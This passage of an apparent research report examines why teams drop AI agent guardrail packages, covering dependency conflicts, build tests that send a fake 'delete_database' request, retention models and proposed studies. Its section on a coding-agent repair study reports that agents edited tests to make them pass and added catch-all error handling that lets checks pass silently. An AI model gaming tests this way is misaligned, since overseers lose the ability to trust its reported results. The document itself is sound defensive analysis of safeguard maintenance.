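  openai_api_base: <server address>

# 0.22
engine: openai
parameters:
  base_url: <server address>
```

Users also had to remove settings that only LangChain recognised. Those who had written their own model connection on top of LangChain had to opt back in or rewrite it. If a configuration names a provider that the new client doesn't support, it fails to load and shows an error message with instructions. Failing at load time is good for a safeguard because the team finds out about the problem at once.

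NVIDIA's official release notes listed only one breaking change, while the changelog marked four, including the removal of LangChain from the required packages.

A default installation of version 0.22 can't cause the conflict that TruLens had, because it places no constraint on LangChain. But a team that opts back in to LangChain installs it with a separate command that specifies no version, so pip has no constraint from NeMo Guardrails to check. An incompatible LangChain release could then install cleanly and fail later. The LangChain plug-in for agents still depends on LangChain's hooks, so its users gained much less from the change.

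The developers also took on more maintenance. They now have to follow changes in OpenAI's interface themselves, including the settings that its reasoning models reject.

### Other remedies for maintainers

A wider version range trades a visible conflict for a possible silent failure on a version that nobody has tested.

Optional components carry the same risk when the host treats the safeguard as optional. This hypothetical code lets an agent start whether or not its safeguard is installed:

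```python
try:
    from guard import check
except ImportError:
    check = None   # the agent runs without the safeguard
```

Testing a safeguard against pre-release versions of the software it attaches to lets its developers adapt it before the release. If a framework's developers publish a preview six weeks ahead, a safeguard that takes 40 days to adapt can be ready on release day. This works only if the preview is close to the final version and the tests cover what the safeguard blocks.

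Backports also avoid the trade, but the work falls on the framework's maintainers, who may have little reason to do it.

A build check can make a silent failure visible if it sends a forbidden request through the whole agent and doesn't just confirm that the safeguard is installed. A hypothetical test might look like this:

```python
def test_guard_blocks_deletion():
    model = FakeModel(tool_call="delete_database")
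    database = FakeDatabase()
    run_agent(model, database)
    assert not database.deleted
```

A build test can use a fake model that always outputs a request to delete the database, and fail if the request gets through. The test works however the safeguard attaches to the agent, and would catch a missing package as well as a renamed field. NeMo Guardrails 0.22 includes a fake model for tests like this. A build test won't detect a gateway that goes down after deployment, so a team that uses a gateway also needs monitoring. Developers can delete the test along with the safeguard, but then they at least know what they are removing.

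### Repairs by AI coding agents

Maintainers have less need to reduce a safeguard's dependence on other software if the safeguard is easy to repair. In *RepoRescue*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well coding agents can make old software work in a modern environment. They collected 193 Python and 122 Java projects whose tests passed in the original environment but failed in a modern one. The modern Python environment used current packages and Python 3.13, the version that LLM Guard never accepted.

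Each agent received the project and the failing environment, with no description of the fault. It had to get the old tests passing without editing them, changing the project's version constraints or installing packages. Five systems attempted the Python projects. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 running in Codex, and the other four were models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. All four Claude Code systems sometimes edited the tests anyway. The success rates for three of the five were:

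| System | Counting all edits | After undoing test edits | New run with test edits blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | 51.8% | 49.7% | Not run |
| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 51.3% | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | 44.6% | 22.8% | 41.5% |

For comparison, pyupgrade, a tool that applies fixed rewriting rules, repaired 14.5 per cent.

Kimi could repair many projects properly but often edited the tests when it could. A team that asks an agent to repair a safeguard should therefore prevent the agent from editing the test that sends a forbidden request.

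Passing the old tests didn't guarantee a working repair. Lin and colleagues examined 34 abandoned Python projects that passed those tests after a repair. Only 22 worked in realistic use, and only 12 of those had a genuine fix with no new faults the researchers could find. Some of the faulty repairs added code that caught every error and kept running. In a safeguard, such code could make a check that used to crash pass every time.

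Another project, PyCG, maps the function calls in a program. Its 29 tests missed a fault that appeared only when the researchers ran PyCG through a modern tool interface. A repaired safeguard could likewise pass its own tests but fail inside the agent's framework.

NeMo Guardrails' move to LangChain 1.x changed imports in 28 files, which resembles the repairs that Lin and colleagues classed as spreading across files. The five systems completed between 61 and 92 per cent of these. Because the classification was based on successful repairs, it leaves out projects that no system could fix. On 14 projects that needed coordinated changes throughout the code, GPT-5.2 in Codex repaired all 14, and each of the other four systems repaired at most two.

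Stronger models have come out since, so current agents would probably do better. But the study measured success rather than cost, and a person still has to check the result. Suppose a repair takes a developer 40 hours by hand, and checking an agent's patch takes 8. If the patch is sound with probability *q*, and the developer otherwise does the repair by hand, the expected time is

8 + 40 × (1 − *q*) hours

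The 12 sound repairs came from a set of 47 abandoned projects, so *q* is about 0.26 and the expected time is 38 hours, which saves almost no time. At a *q* of 0.8, the expected time falls to 16 hours, half of it spent on checking. A test that already sends forbidden requests through the agent would also shorten the checking.

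## Expected uptake and retention of AI agent safeguards

Two recent surveys give some idea of how many agents have safeguards. No study has yet measured how long teams keep them, so forecasts of retention have to use a model with inputs taken from ordinary software packages.

### Current uptake

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 widely used agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. They read public documentation and wrote to the developers, but didn't test the agents. They found no documented guardrails for nine of the products. They found a documented sandbox or virtual machine for nine, limits on what the agent's tools may do for eight, and defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the agent reads) for seven.

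Some of the missing safeguards may exist but be undocumented, since only four developers sent substantive comments. The Index can also overstate protection. Seven of its 13 enterprise products have documented guardrails that customers can set up, but nobody knows how many customers do.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) searched the code repositories of 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars in May 2026 for anything that constrains, checks or monitors the agent's actions.

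| Safeguard | Projects that have it | Share of the 157 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval or authorisation | At least 143 | 91% |
| Sandboxing or isolation | At least 107 | 68% |
| Permission rules | At least 102 | 65% |
| Protection of passwords and keys | At least 99 | 63% |

(Dai and colleagues count each safeguard separately for each kind of risk. The table gives the largest count for each.)

Sandboxes appear in 68 per cent of these projects but only 30 per cent of the Index's products. Part of the gap comes from searching code rather than documentation, and part from the sample, nearly half of which is coding agents. The definition is also broad, so a login check on a program's interface counts as an authorisation control, and a sandbox counts whether or not it works.

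Neither survey separates safeguards that a team wrote into its own agent from those it installed as a package. The difference matters because developers can update a built-in check in the same change that upgrades the framework, but they may have to wait for someone else to update a packaged one. The share of agents that run a packaged guardrail such as NeMo Guardrails is unknown.

The closest thing to a retention figure is for Anthropic's Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users automatically approve all of the agent's actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people give it more freedom as they gain experience. This change in behaviour concerns only one product and is unrelated to version conflicts.

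### A retention model

Suppose a team has installed a safeguard and keeps using the same host. Four quantities determine how often version conflicts cost it that safeguard:

- *λ* is the number of host releases per year that the safeguard doesn't support on arrival.
- *u* is the chance that the team needs such a release before support comes.
- *r* is the chance that the team then removes the safeguard without replacing it.
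- *ρ* is the chance that it later restores the safeguard.

A release leads to a lasting loss only if the team needs it early, removes the safeguard and never restores it. The yearly loss rate is therefore

*h* = *λ* × *u* × *r* × (1 − *ρ*)

(This *h* is a rate, not the adoption delay that the same letter stood for in the formula for extra wait.) If unsupported releases arrive at random and teams respond to each one independently, the share of projects that still have the safeguard after *t* years is

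*retention(t)* = e^(−*ht*)

If a fast-moving host has *λ* = 2, *u* = 0.5, *r* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.5, then *h* = 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and retention is about 90 per cent after one year and 74 per cent after three. If a slow host has *λ* = 0.25 and the same other values, then *h* = 0.0125, and retention is about 99 per cent after one year and 96 per cent after three.

The longer support takes, the more likely the team is to need the release first. If the need is equally likely to arise on any day, and takes *T* days to arise on average, then for a wait of *w* days

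*u* = 1 − e^(−*w*/*T*)

A team with *T* = 60 has a 49 per cent chance of needing the release during a 40-day wait like the one at NeMo Guardrails. The table shows one-year retention for that team and a slower one, with the same *λ*, *r* and *ρ* as for the fast host.

| Wait for support | Retention, *T* = 60 days | Retention, *T* = 180 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 98% | 99% |
| 40 days | 91% | 96% |
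| 90 days | 86% | 92% |
| 180 days | 83% | 88% |

Retention in this table can't fall below 82 per cent, however long the wait, because *r* stays at 0.2. In practice *r* should rise too, since a blocked upgrade causes more problems the longer the team waits. If *r* reached 0.5 by day 180, the prompt team's retention would be 62 per cent instead of 83. At two releases a year, a 180-day wait also means each block starts as the last one ends, so the team's responses would hardly be independent.

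### Which inputs have evidence behind them

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at the fast host's values, which give 90.5 per cent.

| Input | Low value | Retention | High value | Retention | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *λ* | 0.25 | 99% | 6 | 74% | A few case histories |
| *u* | 0.1 | 98% | 0.9 | 84% | Upgrade records of ordinary packages |
| *r* | 0.02 | 99% | 0.5 | 78% | Mostly a guess |
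| *ρ* | 0.1 | 84% | 0.9 | 98% | Removal records of ordinary packages |

Retention is 9 per cent if all four inputs take their worst values and almost 100 per cent if they take their best. The model therefore gives little information about the overall level of retention until somebody measures its inputs. It is more useful for comparisons, such as between a fast host and a slow one.

The evidence for *λ* shows that agent libraries change often, but not how many releases a typical safeguard fails to support. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* traces 23.5 per cent of developers' technical obstacles to version dependencies. A safeguard attached to two frameworks can be late in supporting a new release of either, so the two rates add.

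The value of 0.5 for *u* describes a prompt team and is probably too high for most. In their study of abandoned npm packages, Miller and colleagues tracked how projects responded to new releases that their version constraints didn't let in automatically. Only 17 per cent of 7,916 projects ever took a randomly chosen update, after an average of 10.5 months. For security patches, 44 per cent of 3,857 projects did, after an average of 8.5 months. Some projects went inactive before they could respond, so the shares for active teams are higher. If *u* were 0.17, the fast host's retention would rise to 97 per cent.

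The evidence on *r* is mixed. Developers rarely removed packages after the npm breakages that Venturini and colleagues studied, but often did so when a security fix came in a major release. Neither group was deciding whether to keep a safeguard, and 0.2 is just a value between those extremes.

Better evidence for *ρ* suggests that 0.5 is too optimistic. Liu, Bogdan and Baudry (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Dependency Reclassifications in JavaScript Projects*, reconstructed the dependency lists of 33,087 projects commit by commit. Of the 26,187 that had removed a dependency or changed its role, a third later restored at least one they had removed. But projects remove many dependencies and reverse few of these decisions. For packages needed at runtime, an estimated 12 per cent of first removals or role changes were undone within three years. With *ρ* = 0.12, the fast host's retention is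 84 per cent.

Many of the restorations had an obvious trigger. The developers of stripes-core, part of a library-management system, deleted 62 build packages on 1 February 2021 and restored them all the next day because related packages had stopped working. Removing a guardrail doesn't break anything, which is a reason to expect an even lower *ρ* for safeguards. But a team that removes a safeguard only because of a conflict has a reason to restore it once the conflict ends, as some maintainers did with nearly all of their cooldown settings.

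Restoration can also be slow. In Liu and colleagues' data, restored runtime dependencies had been absent for a median of 180 days. The formula counts a restored safeguard as if it had never been removed. If every restoration took six months, about 86 per cent of the fast host's projects would have a safeguard running at the end of the first year, not 90 per cent.

Projects also drop packages when there is no conflict at all. In the projects that had made at least one removal or role change, an estimated 54 per cent of runtime dependencies went through one within three years. As a constant rate, that is

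−ln(0.46) / 3 ≈ 0.26 per year

This figure overstates ordinary losses because it includes packages that only changed role and leaves out projects that never changed any packages. Taken at face value, it would cut one-year retention to 77 per cent even without conflicts. Adding the fast host's 0.1 for conflicts lowers retention to 70 per cent, with conflicts causing a little over a quarter of the losses.

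### Safeguards that never get installed

A conflict can appear on the day a team first tries a safeguard. If the team gives up then, it never adopts the safeguard, so there is no removal to record.

Suppose 1,000 teams try to install a guardrail library, 200 of them hit a conflict, and half of those give up. That leaves 900 adopters, of whom about 814 still have the library a year later at 90.5 per cent retention. A study that followed only adopters would report the 90.5 per cent but miss the 100 teams that gave up during installation, more than the 86 that left afterwards. Its retention rate would also be higher than if all 1,000 teams had installed the library, because the adopters are mostly teams whose software suited it.

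Such conflicts can easily arise in agent projects. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* reports that the agent framework CrewAI pins LiteLLM and pydantic strictly, which often makes it incompatible with other frameworks. A team couldn't have installed Guardrails AI alongside a framework that pinned a LiteLLM version above Guardrails AI's cap.

The same study reports that 96 per cent of its most-starred projects combine two or more agent frameworks, which would increase the chance of a clash. This is hard to reconcile with the study's table, where the ten leading frameworks appear only 199 times across 1,575 repositories. The 96 per cent figure may include many smaller frameworks, or cover fewer projects than it seems to.

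Coding agents may affect installation too. Twist and Zhang found that they specify a version for 75 per cent of the dependencies they add. An exact pin is more likely to conflict with a safeguard's own version constraints, but the figure also counts lower bounds, which do much less harm.

Some evidence by analogy suggests that people favour safety software that works the first time. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run the code for 31 benchmarks that test language models for safety problems such as prompt injection. Only 39 per cent ran without modification, which matches 12 of 31 and so seems to count the four benchmarks with no public code as failures. Some broke because they used OpenAI's Python library without specifying a version, and version 1.0 changed how programs call it.

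Benchmarks gained citations faster if their code was ready to run, but not if it needed repairs. Code quality, by standard measures, made no difference. Citations are only a rough proxy for use, and well-known authors also attracted more of them. A researcher who needs a particular benchmark may also tolerate more repair work than a team trying out an optional guardrail.

### Five predictions

These predictions concern projects that adopt a safeguard during 2027, each followed for at least a year. Switching to another safeguard that does the same job counts as retention. A fast host has at least two releases a year that the safeguard doesn't support when they come out, and a slow host has at most one every two years. The confidence levels are judgements, not results of the model.

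| Prediction | Confidence | Result that would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-year retention of libraries and plug-ins is at least 3 percentage points lower on fast hosts than on slow ones | 65% | A gap of less than 3 points, or one in the other direction |
| On fast hosts, teams keep separate services and operating-system limits longer than libraries and plug-ins | 60% | Equal or lower one-year retention for services and operating-system limits |
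| When a safeguard blocks a release the team needs, teams with a legal or contractual duty to keep it remove it at most half as often as other teams | 75% | A removal rate more than half that of other teams |
| Fewer than a third of the safeguards removed during a conflict return within a year of a compatible release | 70% | A third or more return |
| Guardrail libraries that install without conflict in more agent projects gain users faster | 60% | No such relationship among libraries that started with similar numbers of users |

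With the inputs used for the fast host, the first gap in the model is 7 points. If *u* is 0.17, as it might be for ordinary projects, the gap shrinks to 2.5 points and the prediction fails. The 65 per cent figure reflects a belief that teams with safeguards upgrade more promptly than most.

The second prediction is less certain because a safeguard that avoids version conflicts can still take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring. Teams may drop sandboxes for that reason about as often as they drop libraries that cause version conflicts.

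An enforced duty to keep a safeguard should lower *r*. The third prediction covers only whether the team keeps the safeguard, not whether they weaken it.

The 12 per cent restoration rate in JavaScript projects suggests that well under a third of teams that remove a safeguard will restore it. The probability assigned to this prediction is only 70 per cent because teams that removed a safeguard reluctantly may behave more like the maintainers who restored their cooldown settings.

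The fifth prediction could fail if teams choose guardrails mainly by the maker's reputation and put up with whatever installation work follows.

### A study that could test them

Researchers could test most of these predictions with public records. They would list every guardrail library available on a given date, including those without known conflicts, and then find the agent projects that use each one. Miller and colleagues used World of Code, an index of nearly all public open-source code, to find the users of abandoned packages, and researchers could use it here too.

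The researchers would compare successive versions of each project's manifest (the file that declares its dependencies) and lock file. They could follow the method of Liu and colleagues, who tracked each package by name, recorded when it disappeared and returned, and ignored moves between manifests in the same repository.

Dating the conflicts takes more work. Each time the host released a version, the researchers would have a package manager resolve the project's dependencies with that version, once with the safeguard and once without it, using only packages available that day. A block begins when the dependencies resolve only without the safeguard, and it ends when they resolve both ways. The researchers would have to exclude safeguard releases older than the one in use, because the package manager might otherwise avoid the conflict by picking an early release with no upper bound.

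These dates would give *λ* and the length of each wait. Removals during a block would give an estimate of *r*, and later returns would give one of *ρ*. The hardest input to observe is *u*, because a team that needs a release but waits may leave no trace. Failed upgrade attempts and complaints in the project's issues would reveal some of these teams.

Some projects become inactive during the study, and counting them as successes would inflate retention. Miller and colleagues therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts a project only while it is active. Suppose 100 projects adopt a safeguard, 20 become inactive in month six with it still installed, and 8 of the remaining 80 remove it in month nine. Estimated retention is 1 − 8/80 = 90 per cent, whereas counting all 100 projects would give 92 per cent.

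The study would also need to follow other packages with the same host and similarly tight constraints, including some the agent can't run without, such as a database connector, and some that are optional, such as a charting add-on. If teams remove blocking safeguards no more often than blocking database connectors, premise 4 is wrong about what makes safeguards different. If they remove safeguards as often as charting add-ons, the premise holds, but teams remove safeguards more because they are optional than because they are protective.

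A small sample won't do. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between retention rates *p₁* and *p₂* at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

projects. To tell 97 per cent from 94, that is roughly 750 projects on fast hosts and 750 on slow ones. Dai and colleagues' 157 projects are far too few, even if every one of them used a packaged safeguard.

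### What the study would miss

Most commercial agents are private. Of the 30 products in the Index, 23 are fully closed, and the Index doesn't include companies' internal agents. Legal duties probably apply to private agents more often than to hobby projects on GitHub, so testing the third prediction would require a survey or confidential access to company records.

A manifest also can't show whether a safeguard is switched on. Claude Code has an option that disables every permission prompt, and a developer can use it without changing any dependency. Even active prompts may do little, since users approve 97 per cent of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which lets the agent work for longer without asking, the default on several plans. This replaced manual approval for many users for reasons unrelated to compatibility,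 and it would not appear in any project's dependency list.

Researchers could check for disabled safeguards by running each version of an agent and sending it a forbidden request. Dai and colleagues found tests for prompt injection or similar attacks in only 8 of the 157 projects, so researchers would have to write most of these tests themselves.

A safeguard can remain listed in a project's manifest after it is no longer part of the running agent. JavaScript projects list packages needed only for development in a separate section, which production installations skip. Among the histories of runtime dependencies that changed in Liu and colleagues' data, 9.8 per cent were moves into that section. The study should count such a move as a removal when the package is a safeguard.

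Separate services and operating-system limits often don't appear in manifests. A team may configure them in deployment files or on the machine itself, where their removal is harder to see. Missed removals would make them look more durable than libraries and could appear to confirm the second prediction. The researchers should therefore test it only on projects whose deployment files are public.

The cause of a removal can be unclear even when its date is known. In Liu and colleagues' data, about 62 per cent of the runtime packages that projects permanently removed were deleted in the same commit as at least one other package, often as part of a general clean-up. If a project removes a guardrail that is blocking an upgrade, but deletes a dozen unused packages in the same commit, the conflict may not be the reason. Commit messages will show the reason in some of these cases, and the researchers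 should report the rest separately instead of attributing them to either the conflict or the clean-up.
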